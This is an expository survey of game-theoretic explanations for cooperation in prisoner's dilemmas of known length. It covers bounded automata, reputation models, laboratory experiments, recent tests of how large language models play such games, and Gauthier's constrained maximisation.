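Such charges can justify Roy Radner's approximate equilibrium, in which players ignore small gains. Halpern and Pass point out that switching strategies may itself carry a charge. If the charge for replacing his trigger strategy is more than 1 point, Bill no longer gains by defecting in round 100, and the approximate equilibrium becomes an exact one. They acknowledge that a high enough charge could make any strategy an equilibrium, so the model could "explain" almost any behaviour. They reply that people do keep to strategies they know are not the best because changing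 them is a nuisance.

An outside penalty could also cancel the gain from a late betrayal. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) proposes using deposits to restore cooperation in finitely repeated games. In the cap game, Bill would have no reason to defect in round 100 if doing so lost him a deposit worth more than 1 point.

Halpern and Pass get a more specific prediction by subtracting points for using memory. They use tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. In their model a program receives that move as an input in every round, so tit-for-tat needs no memory. Without the deduction, the best reply to tit-for-tat would be to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which requires keeping track of the round number. With a discount factor of 0.95, the 1 point that Bill would gain by defecting in round 100 is worth about 0.006 points at the start of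 the game. If the deduction for using memory is larger than that, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. In a longer game, a smaller deduction is enough.

*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mor and Rosenschein) limits computing time instead. The game lasts for a fixed number of clock ticks, and if either player fails to move during a tick, both get 0 for it. Checking whether the partner has just cooperated takes one simple comparison, which fits into a tick. Comparing a counter with the length of the game takes longer, because the numbers have several digits. If Bill stops to check the counter in tick 99, the delay counts as a betrayal under Rose's trigger strategy. He then gets 0 in tick 99 and 1 in tick 100, totalling 295 instead of 300.

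This works only if the players don't learn the game's length until it starts. If Bill knew it earlier, he could prepare a program that defects at the right moment without having to check. Mor and Rosenschein therefore assume that design time or memory is finite, so that a player can't prepare a strategy for every possible length.

A player may also have limited recall, so that their moves can depend only on the last few rounds. Aumann and Sorin trace interest in this limit to a calculation that Aumann, Kurz and Cave made in 1978 for an endless prisoner's dilemma. If each player remembers only the partner's last move, there are eight strategies, each consisting of an opening move and a reply to each of the partner's two possible moves. The three researchers deleted every strategy that was never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, then repeated this with the rest. Only tit-for-tat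 was left, but they had no theory to explain why.

Aumann and Sorin later proved a theorem about an easier kind of game, in which one outcome is best for everyone. For example, two players might get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Even over many rounds, they can stay stuck at B. Suppose, though, that each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is following a fixed rule with limited recall, and that the possible rules include always choosing A and always choosing B. Then, in a long enough game, every equilibrium in which the players don't randomise gives them close to 2 each.

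In the proof, a player who is stuck playing B can pretend to be a rule that always chooses A, which gives the partner a reason to choose A too. The partner can safely experiment to find out which rule they face, because a rule with short recall soon stops reacting to the experiment. A rule with a long memory might punish the partner for ever, so the partner might not dare to try. Aumann and Sorin conclude that long memories for past grievances make cooperation less likely. Their theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

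Short memories don't prevent cooperation in endless games either. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), which studies firms that set prices with learning algorithms, cites a proof by Barlo and colleagues that, in the games they studied, the folk theorem holds even when players use only strategies that depend on the previous round. For competing firms, this kind of cooperation means collusion, and their customers pay higher prices.

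### Who decides how large the machines are

Neyman's theorems assume a size limit that the players can't change. Hernández and Solan (2018), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, object that players often don't know each other's limits and can add capacity when it benefits them. If Bill has a limit of 99 states and can add one more, he can betray Rose in round 100. Yue and Mengrui, in their lecture slides *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, call Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's result "fragile" because a larger automaton can get a higher payoff.

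Charging for each state might seem to solve this. A machine that counts to 100 has 98 more states than the trigger machine, so a price of slightly more than 0.01 points per state would cancel the gain of 1. But the same price gives Rose a reason to remove her machine's punishment state, which it never uses while both players cooperate. Her machine would then always cooperate, and Bill would replace his with one that always defects. Rubinstein shows that this problem arises even if players care about simplicity only when it costs them nothing in payoff. (Halpern and Pass avoid it because tit-for-tat needs no memory in their model, so Rose would save nothing by giving up her threat.)

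For an endless game in which players care about their long-run average payoff, Rubinstein's solution is to have both machines carry out the punishment first. Each machine starts in a state called "Showoff", where it defects until its partner defects too. It then moves to "Cooperative", where it cooperates until its partner defects, which sends it back to Showoff. Both machines therefore defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, so each player averages 3. A player who switched to a one-state machine would save a state but lose payoff, because against this machine always defecting averages 2.5 and always cooperating averages 0.

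This solution fails if players can discard states that their machines have finished using, since no machine uses Showoff after the first round. Rubinstein found that under this stricter condition the players can only defect constantly or follow a cycle in which one gives while the other keeps. If they take equal turns, they average 2 each.

Hernández and Solan found that the folk theorem for endless games can hold again if players choose their machines at random and each state reduces their payoff by a positive amount, as that amount falls towards zero. The machines begin by punishing each other, then follow a long fixed sequence of moves, and finally settle into the intended pattern. Hernández and Solan compare this to two strangers who exchange threats, make small talk and then get down to business. Some states used in the fixed sequence also run the final pattern, and because each player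 chose their machine at random, the other can't tell which ones.

### What happens when a machine makes a mistake

Mor and Rosenschein criticise automata models because the patterns that fill a machine's memory would "collapse in the presence of noise". A single wrong move during a playback looks the same as failing to remember the card, and the punishment is permanent defection.

The simple trigger machine has the same weakness. If each machine makes the wrong move 1% of the time, the chance that both get through 100 rounds without a mistake is about 13%. On average, the first mistake comes around round 50.

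However, simple machines need not be this unforgiving. Suppose Rose and Bill are each using one of Rubinstein's Showoff machines, and Bill's defects by mistake while the two are cooperating. Rose's machine goes back to Showoff and defects in the next round, which sends Bill's machine to Showoff too. Both then defect once and return to cooperation. The mistake disrupts three rounds, including the one in which it happened. The objection is therefore much stronger against the memory-filling patterns than against small machines in general.

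### A simple machine against an unlimited reasoner

If only one player has a limit, the other may be able to exploit it. In Halpern and Pass's model, suppose that using memory reduces Rose's payoff but not Bill's. If the reduction is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which she plays tit-for-tat while he cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects. Without discounting, he gets 301 and she gets 297, as they would if she had bound herself to the trigger strategy in advance.

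Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet showed in *Bounded versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989) that the limited player can also come out ahead. In their endless game, one player must use a finite automaton that can get from any state to any other. This rules out the trigger machine, which never leaves its punishment state. The other player has no limit on their reasoning. Since no mistake against such a machine does permanent harm, the unlimited player can experiment until they find the best reply. This is a dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any other strategy whichever machine they face. The limited player can take advantage of this by choosing a machine whose best reply suits them.

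For example, Rose can use this four-state machine to hold Bill to the lopsided arrangement in which he gives every time and she gives only two times in three:

| State | Rose's move | Next state if Bill cooperates | Next state if Bill defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gift (start) | Cooperate | Second gift | Punish |
| Second gift | Cooperate | Keep | Punish |
| Keep | Defect | First gift | Punish |
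| Punish | Defect | Keep | Punish |

If Bill always cooperates, he averages 2 and Rose averages 3⅓. His best alternative is to defect on each second gift, which earns him 3 and then 4, but he then gets 0 for two rounds before Rose gives again. That averages 1.75, and constant defection averages 1. However clever Bill is, he can do no better than always cooperate. Rose's advantage comes from her machine's fixed strategy, so it depends on Bill being able to work out what that strategy is.

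Simplicity gives no such advantage in games of pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Neyman describes a result by Elchanan Ben-Porath that a machine with enough extra states can eventually predict a smaller one and win every round. But it has to be enormously larger, because it has almost no lasting advantage if the logarithm of its size is small compared with the smaller machine's size.

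### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

These models limit the machines but assume that the players who choose them can work out which machine is best. Gilboa (1988) found in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* that this is relatively easy if the opponents' machines are known and the number of players is fixed. Otherwise, the time required can grow too quickly for any practical method.

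According to *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990), the problem is also hard when a player is uncertain about the opponent's machine, unless there is a known limit on how many machines the opponent might be using. The business-card pattern depends on this kind of uncertainty, so the random cards that stop Bill from preparing a betrayal can also make it harder for him to check whether another machine would do better.

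Finding an equilibrium of the whole game is a separate problem. For two players in an endless game, the folk theorem gives a practical method, because the harshest punishment each can impose on the other is easy to compute. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) showed in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that no efficient method exists for three or more players, unless a whole class of apparently intractable problems can be solved efficiently. This is true even for approximate equilibria and when every payoff is −1, 0 or 1.

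Their proof adds a "kibitzer", or meddling spectator, to an ordinary game played once. In each round of the repeated game, the kibitzer picks a player and suggests a different move. If that move would have earned the player more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference. If it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. The kibitzer can be sure of profiting unless the others are playing an equilibrium of the original game. Any equilibrium of the repeated game with the kibitzer therefore reveals an equilibrium of the original game. Finding an equilibrium of the original game is believed to be hard even with two players.

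There are two ways around this result. One is to look for a weaker kind of equilibrium. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) does this by computing a "coarse correlated equilibrium", in which the players' moves can be linked and no player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the arrangement.

Halpern, Pass and Lior Seeman took the other approach in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2014) and assumed that the players themselves have limited computing power. Part of the difficulty with three players is that two of them must punish the third with random moves that they choose separately. If the two can secretly coordinate those moves, they can act as a single opponent, and the best punishment becomes easy to compute. In their method, the two do this by sending each other encrypted messages. Under standard assumptions about the security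 of encryption, the players can then find an approximate equilibrium efficiently. The method would fail against an ideal maximiser, who could break the encryption without effort and predict the punishment.

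## People in games with a known end

In laboratory prisoner's dilemmas of known length, cooperation usually starts high and drops sharply in the last few rounds, whereas backward induction predicts that it would never start. The memory limits that keep small automata cooperating can't explain why many people cooperate in a ten-round game, because anyone can count to ten.

The best-known explanation assumes that players are rational and selfish but slightly unsure about each other. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that even a small chance of meeting a reciprocator can give a selfish player a reason to act like one.

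### A partner who might be a reciprocator

Two rounds of the cap game remain, and Rose has cooperated so far. Bill thinks she is playing tit-for-tat with probability p and will otherwise defect in both rounds. He plans to defect in the last round in any case, so he only has to choose what to do in the round before it.

| Bill's plan | Rose plays tit-for-tat | Rose defects twice | Expected total |
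|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 6p |
| Defect twice | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 3p |

Cooperating once is at least as good as defecting twice when 1 + 6p ≥ 2 + 3p, which means **p ≥ 1/3**.

Now suppose that if Rose isn't playing tit-for-tat, she is as selfish and calculating as Bill. She defects in the last two rounds, since Bill will defect in the final round whatever she does. But if she defects with three rounds left, Bill learns that she is selfish, and both defect from then on, so she gets 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If she instead cooperates and p is at least 1/3, Bill will cooperate again in the next round, when she can defect, so she gets 3 + 4 + 1 = 8.

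A selfish Rose therefore imitates tit-for-tat with three rounds left, and she has even more reason to do so earlier. In a ten-round game with p of at least 1/3, there is an equilibrium in which both players are certain to cooperate for the first eight rounds. A selfish Rose then defects in round 9, and both defect in round 10. She gets 29 and Bill gets 25, while betraying him in round 1 would have given her only 13. Bill knows all along that she may be pretending, but he still benefits from cooperating.

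If p is smaller, reputation needs more rounds to work. Suppose p is 0.1 and 50 rounds remain. Bill can cooperate until Rose first defects and then defect for good. Compared with both always defecting, he gains 2 points a round if she is playing tit-for-tat and loses at most 1 point in total if she isn't, so his expected gain is at least 9 points. A selfish Rose who imitates tit-for-tat finishes at most 4 points behind him, so she can also get most of that gain. If she defected openly, she could gain at most 3 points over mutual defection.

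Kreps and colleagues turned this comparison into a theorem that limits the number of rounds in which either player defects. The limit depends on p and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. With the cap game's payoffs, a selfish Rose imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than 5/p + 2 rounds remain. If the players also avoid any equilibrium that is worse for them than another available one, neither defects while more than 5/p + 3 rounds remain. When p = 0.1, this second threshold is 53 rounds, so they cooperate for at least the first 47 rounds of a 100-round game and the first 947 rounds of a 1,000-round game.

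The bounds are loose, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, the partner is almost certain to play tit-for-tat, yet the bound allows defection in the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the last one. For a ten-round laboratory game with p = 0.1, the bound exceeds ten rounds, so it does not guarantee any cooperation.

Bill himself need not doubt that Rose is selfish. Suppose he knows she is, but she isn't sure that he knows. She still imitates tit-for-tat to try to deceive him, and he pretends to be deceived because he gains from it too. The same happens if she knows that he knows, but he isn't sure that she does. Cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as Rose's selfishness is not common knowledge.

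The result depends on what kind of partner the players have in mind. In a second version of the model, each player thinks the other may enjoy mutual cooperation enough not to want to betray it. Long cooperation is again an equilibrium, but only if both players have this doubt. Constant defection can now be an equilibrium too, whereas the possibility of a tit-for-tat player rules it out.

The theory doesn't explain where such players come from. In *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, Guttman tries to do so with an evolutionary model that includes rational players and produces the uncertainty that Kreps and colleagues assumed.

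### Fixed and random endings

People might also cooperate out of kindness or habit, or because they haven't thought about the end of the game. In that case, a known last round should make little difference to them. Pedro Dal Bó tested this in an experiment published in 2005. Some pairs of students played for exactly one, two or four rounds. Other pairs played games with a 0, 1/2 or 3/4 chance of another round after each one, so the expected lengths were also one, two and four rounds. No two students met in more than one game, so they could not carry a reputation between games.

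Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, give the percentage of choices that were cooperative:

| Expected rounds | Fixed ending | Random ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 27.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 37.6% |

The students responded to knowing when the game would end. Kindness alone can't explain the gap, because a kind player has as much reason to cooperate in a game of exactly four rounds as in one that lasts four rounds on average. About one choice in ten was cooperative even when no later round could follow, and concern for others or confusion may explain those choices.

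Results from the fixed-length games also don't fully fit backward induction. Cooperation was no more common in two-round games than in one-round games, but it was twice as common in four-round games. Length shouldn't matter to players with common knowledge of rationality, but it does in the reputation model, where a partner's trust is worth more when there are more rounds left to use it.

### Whether practice brings defection forward

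Players' behavior in a single game can't show whether they are building a reputation or haven't yet worked out the backward reasoning, but how it changes with experience might. If people cooperate only because the reasoning is hard, they should defect earlier as they learn it. If they cooperate because some partners really are reciprocators, they might learn that too and keep cooperating.

Two early experiments seemed to give opposite results. In 1986, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported an experiment in which 35 people each played 25 ten-round games, with a new partner for every game. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end, and the point from which both players defected moved earlier with practice. Selten and Stoecker took this as a sign that people were learning backward induction, though slowly, since players still cooperated for most of each game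 after playing 25 of them.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) tested the reputation model. Some people kept the same partner for each ten-round game, while others changed partners every round and so could not build a reputation. Another group knew they had an even chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, which raised their p far above what most people would otherwise assume. The responses strongly supported the reputation model. But the first defection came later as people gained experience, whereas Selten and Stoecker had found that it came earlier. According to Povey's *Bounded Rationality and the Limits to Altruism* (2022), Andreoni and Miller concluded that most people build reputations and a minority are truly altruistic.

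Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined the raw data from five earlier experiments, with 340 participants in total, and added a new experiment to find out why the results disagreed. The combined data showed the same conflict, with average cooperation rising with practice in games longer than eight rounds and falling in games shorter than eight. The average round of first defection moved earlier with practice only in games of four rounds or fewer.

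They explain this as two kinds of learning happening at once. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they settle on a threshold strategy, cooperating with a cooperative partner until a chosen round and defecting from then on. This removes many early defections, so the average first defection comes later. But players who already use threshold strategies gradually choose earlier thresholds. Whether cooperation seems to be growing or unravelling depends on which change is faster. Embrey and colleagues found that in every treatment, once the erratic players had adopted threshold strategies, defection gradually started earlier.

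Embrey and colleagues also tested the common belief that longer games produce more cooperation because people can't reason back through so many rounds. But longer games also make cooperation more valuable. In the cap game, suppose every partner either always defects or cooperates until betrayed. Over two rounds, cooperating until betrayed beats always defecting only if at least half of all partners are cooperators. Over four rounds, one in six is enough, and over ten rounds, one in 18. In their new experiment, they compared games of different lengths, choosing payoffs that kept this share the same. Cooperation in the first round was then similar in the shorter and longer games.

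This counts against limited reasoning as the main reason people start out cooperating in longer games. Limited reasoning still seems to explain why unravelling takes so long. Players needed many games to settle on threshold strategies, and the thresholds then moved so slowly that an ordinary laboratory session was too short to show where they would stop. Embrey and colleagues simulated longer play with a learning model fitted to each participant. In simulations of the treatments that most favoured cooperation, cooperation kept declining but could remain substantial even after long practice.

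### A month of daily games

*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that avoided the time limit by running online for 20 consecutive weekdays. Of the 113 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 94 completed the experiment. Each day, participants played 20 ten-round games, with a new anonymous partner for each game. In each round, both players earned 5 if they both cooperated and 3 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 1.

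On the first day, more than 80% of players cooperated in round 1, compared with 40–60% in most earlier studies. Over the first week, players defected earlier and earlier, as Embrey and colleagues would expect. But Mao and colleagues found that from about day 7, the round in which players first defected did not differ significantly from one day to the next.

The averages combined two groups of players. Of the 94 players, 58 cooperated at first but gradually began defecting earlier in the game, mostly between rounds 7 and 10. The other 36 almost never defected first, even in round 10. From the second day on, these "resilient cooperators" earned significantly less than everyone else but kept cooperating. In a final survey, 38 people said that they had deliberately cooperated for as long as their partner did. Limited reasoning is unlikely to explain this, because after hundreds of games they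 knew that others were taking advantage of them.

The presence of this group gives the selfish players a reason not to defect too early. With these payoffs, the threshold of 1/3 for the last two rounds becomes 1/2, so a 40% chance of meeting a resilient cooperator isn't enough to keep everyone else cooperating through round 9. It is enough to stop the unravelling later on. Suppose that 40% of players never defect first and that all the others plan to start defecting in the same round. One selfish player can start a round before the others or hold out until round 10:

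| Round in which the others start defecting | Average points from starting one round earlier | Average points from holding out until round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.0 | 49.6 |
| 9 | 48.0 | 47.2 |
| 8 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 7 | 44.0 | 44.8 |

A player gains by defecting earlier than the others if they start in round 9 or 10. Once the others start in round 8, defecting even earlier no longer helps, because it gives up too many rounds of cooperation with the resilient players. Round 8 is close to the range of thresholds that Mao and colleagues observed. If only 20% of players were resilient, unravelling would continue back to about round 3 by the same calculation.

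The experiment therefore supports a version of the reputation model in which the reciprocators really exist. The majority behaved much like the selfish players in that model, cooperating while it benefited them and defecting near the end. They could keep this up for a month only because a large minority had some other motive, such as concern for others or a norm of fairness.

How far this applies elsewhere depends on the size of that minority. Mechanical Turk workers may be unusually cooperative, and the participants could guess that they would meet the same people again, although they couldn't recognise them. Breaks also affected cooperation, which in rounds 9 and 10 slipped a little during each day and recovered overnight, by about 17 and 14 percentage points. According to Povey, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey estimated that players in experiments with the stack-taking game that Aumann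 and Brandenburger analysed behaved as if only 5% of people were altruists.

The resilient players must also be able to keep playing despite their losses. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread at the expense of others. Cooperation could flourish for long periods, but defectors eventually exploited cooperators until cooperation disappeared. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who earned less still came back the next day.

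### Cooperation that changes the players

All these accounts treat a player's motives as fixed, whether selfish or kind. *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002) proposes instead that people come to care about each other by cooperating. Each player starts completely selfish. After every round of unbroken cooperation, players give a little more weight to the average payoff of everyone in the game and a little less to their own. If anyone defects, they all become completely selfish again.

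Suppose the weight that Bill puts on his own payoff falls by 10% after each round of cooperation. By round 10, the last, it has fallen to 0.39, and he puts the remaining 0.61 on the average payoff. If he betrays Rose in that round, he gets 4 but the average is only 2. He values this at 0.39 × 4 + 0.61 × 2 = 2.8, which is less than the 3 he gets by cooperating. He therefore cooperates, even though his choice can't affect any later rounds.

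In the early rounds, Bill is still selfish enough to be tempted to betray, but he would lose many rounds of cooperation if he did. Cooperating throughout is then an equilibrium, even though the number of rounds is common knowledge. With these numbers, this requires a game of at least eight rounds. In a shorter game, the players would still be too selfish at the end, and the usual backward reasoning would apply.

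When the temptation to defect is larger, cooperation can fail in the middle of the game. By then the players have less future cooperation to lose than at the start, and they may not yet care enough about each other to resist. Milchtaich and Weiss prove that in their model, cooperation that is worthwhile in the first round and in the closing phase is also worthwhile in between, as long as the chance of another round never falls before the closing phase.

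They also give an example where this fails. Two players may cooperate for up to 40 rounds, but they don't know whether a lone defector would get 38 points or nothing. Games in which a lone defector would get 38 points tend to end sooner, so the players become more confident with each round that a defector would get nothing. Cooperation is worthwhile in every round except the fifteenth, where defecting is very slightly better. That one round prevents cooperation in all the earlier ones, because neither player can expect cooperation to survive past round 15.

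Milchtaich and Weiss cite as evidence a labour-market experiment by Brown and colleagues. Seven firms hired from a pool of ten workers over 15 rounds. After accepting a wage, each worker chose how much effort to put in, and effort raised the firm's profit at the worker's expense. In the last round, workers put in more effort the longer they had been with the same firm, although selfish workers would have done the minimum because they had no job left to protect.

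Brown and colleagues call this loyalty, but it could also be selection. Firms tended to rehire workers who made enough effort, so the people in the longest relationships may have been the most conscientious from the start. Mao and colleagues' experiment doesn't support acquired loyalty either, since most of their players betrayed partners earlier as they gained experience. But those partners were anonymous and changed every ten rounds, so players had little chance to become attached.

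### Language models and the end of the game

Researchers have run similar experiments with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A program describes the payoffs, the ending and the earlier moves in a written prompt, and the model replies with a choice and usually a reason. This makes it easy to change the ending without changing the rest of the game.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in tournaments against ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and the trigger strategy. Strategies that scored higher in one phase got more copies in the next. The prompt stated a 10%, 25% or 75% chance that the game would end after each round. A lone defector got 5, compared with 4 in the cap game. With these payoffs, a trigger strategy can sustain cooperation when the chance of another round is at least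 1/2, so it can do so when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, but not 75%.

| Model | Cooperation at 10% | Cooperation at 25% | Cooperation at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 81% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 63% | 47% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 85% | 77% | 2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating when the game was likely to end soon, which is roughly the right strategy according to the theory. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever, and selection had removed all its copies from that tournament by the third phase. In a separate tournament with a 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku all cooperated more than 90% of the time.

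Each tournament ran only once, and the mix of opponents changed as it went on, so the ending may not explain all the differences. Payne and Alloui-Cros also cite the models' written reasons, which often mention the chance of the game ending, as evidence that the models took it into account. But the models didn't always use it well. One Gemini agent, playing against a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, gave the 25% chance of ending as a reason to defect. Against that opponent, returning to cooperation would have earned about 9 points on average, compared with less than 6 for constant defection.

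Zheng and colleagues repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Two of the experiment's games differ only in wording, which makes them a useful check. One has exactly one round, and the other has no chance of a second round. The students in Dal Bó's experiment cooperated about 10% of the time in both.

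| Model | Exactly one round | No chance of a second round | Exactly four rounds | 75% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% | 47% | 37% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 100% | 31% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 63% | 41% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% | 3% | 21% | 14% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet always cooperated when the prompt mentioned a chance of continuing, even when that chance was zero. In the one-round game, the six models together cooperated twice as often under the random wording as under the fixed wording (33% against 16%). Each model made only 32 choices in each version, but a gap as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is unlikely to be a coincidence.

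The models also didn't cooperate more when the game was likely to last longer. Their average cooperation rate stayed at 38% when the chance of another round rose from 50% to 75%, even though steady mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at about 54% with these payoffs. Among Dal Bó's students, the rate rose from 27% to 38%. The three models that reasoned at length before answering played differently from one another. With a 75% chance of another round, o1 and R1 defected almost every time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in about two-thirds of its choices.

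*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found a similar reliance on wording in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The models played a public goods game, a group version of the prisoner's dilemma. In each of ten rounds, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing one costs the giver 0.6 but brings the group 1.6. Human contributions usually decline over the rounds.

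The Qwen models' contributions stayed level or rose. They gave more when the prompt described an indefinite ending than when it described a fixed one, but they didn't cut their contributions in the last round, even when the prompt identified it. Teo concludes that the models match a style of play to the general type of game and don't reason from the current round. If so, their cooperation has a different cause from that of the selfish majority in Mao and colleagues' study, who paid close attention to when the game would end.

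Testing backward induction requires players who know when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which treated models' cooperation in 89–95% of choices throughout a 15-round game as a departure from backward induction. The prompts had never mentioned how long the game would last, so cooperation could have been an equilibrium.

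In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 newer models and told them in the prompt that there would be ten rounds. Affonso did not vary the ending. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro also dropped to zero in the last round. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in round 10, compared with the 10–20% that Affonso gives for people.

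Affonso likens the Gemini pattern to the reputation-building of Kreps and colleagues. The pattern matches Bill's play in the ten-round example, where he cooperates for nine rounds and then defects. Affonso suggests that training made cooperation valuable in itself to the Claude models, but allows that they may just not apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

The 57% is also an average over fixed opponents, some of which defect from the start. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after only 4.5% of its opponents' defections and after 93% of their cooperative moves, so it probably cooperated well over 57% of the time in the last round with partners that had cooperated. The newest models played each opponent only once in each game, so the percentages are rough.

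AI companies have since replaced all these models, and one version's behavior may reveal little about the next version's. In Affonso's comparisons, the cooperation rate across all rounds of the cooperation games fell from 50% (GPT-4o mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) for OpenAI's small models. Over a similar period, it rose from 8% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 57% (Gemini 3 Flash) for Google's Flash models.

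## Agents that can read each other before a single meeting

Suppose Bill and Rose will meet only once, to swap a single pair of caps. With no reputations to protect, both would normally defect. This can change if, before choosing, each sees something of how the other decides, because Rose can then base her choice on what kind of agent Bill is.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that self-interested people would do better to become "constrained maximisers" than to remain "straightforward maximisers". A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, and so defects in any single prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who seem likely enough to do the same. According to Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993), she cooperates if she expects to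 get more by doing so than she would from mutual defection. In the cap game, Rose therefore cooperates if she thinks the chance that Bill will cooperate is above one in three, even though she knows that defecting would earn her 1 more.

If everyone could read everyone else perfectly, constrained maximisers would get 3 with each other and 1 with anyone else, while straightforward maximisers would always get 1. Gauthier thought real people were only "translucent", meaning that others can often tell what they are like but sometimes get it wrong. His argument then depends on three numbers:

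- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- p is the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Otherwise both defect.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a defector for one of her own kind.

Mutual defection pays 1. Recognising a fellow constrained maximiser adds 2 to that, and trusting a defector by mistake takes away 1. A straightforward maximiser adds 3 whenever he deceives a constrained one. The expected payoffs are therefore:

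- Constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 3rq

The constrained maximiser does better when 2rp > (1 − r)q + 3rq. The right-hand side equals q(1 + 2r), so dividing by 2rq gives **p/q > 1 + 1/(2r)**.

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 100% | 1.5 |

If half the population are constrained maximisers, p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, they average 1.5 and straightforward maximisers average 1.3. At the same p and q, if fewer than a quarter were constrained maximisers, they would do worse than straightforward ones, and a self-interested newcomer would have no reason to join them. If p/q is below 1.5, constrained maximisers do worse whatever their share of the population.

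*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds the possibility of accidental exploitation, where one constrained maximiser recognises the other but the other fails to recognise her. In the cap game this makes no difference on average, because with each gift the giver always loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. If each recognises the other with probability p, each still expects to gain 3p − p = 2p.

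### Whether to act on a useful disposition

The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that it would be better still to seem trustworthy and then break one's promises. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to keep up the pretence or, in effect, that q is small compared with p. This may be true in a village but not among strangers.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, also objects that a disposition can be worth having and still be irrational to act on. In one example, two people who can read each other live on a desert island. One has a bomb and tries to enslave the other with threats, so the other makes himself someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Becoming disposed to ignore threats was a sensible gamble, but acting on that disposition now would kill them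 both.

Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. He later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit then changed the story so that the disposition had once saved the islander's life, which made it rational under the revised rule, too, for him to die for a coconut. Gauthier could require instead that the disposition be worth having at the moment of acting, but then he would lose his argument for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps Rose while Bill is deciding whether to deal with her. After he has committed himself, she would be better off not being trustworthy if she could break her word quickly and in secret.

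Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a similar point. If Rose could not drop her disposition, Bill would have the guarantee he needs, but she would be cooperating because something forced her to, not because it was rational. Macintosh proposes that she instead change her preferences so that she most wants to cooperate with similar people.

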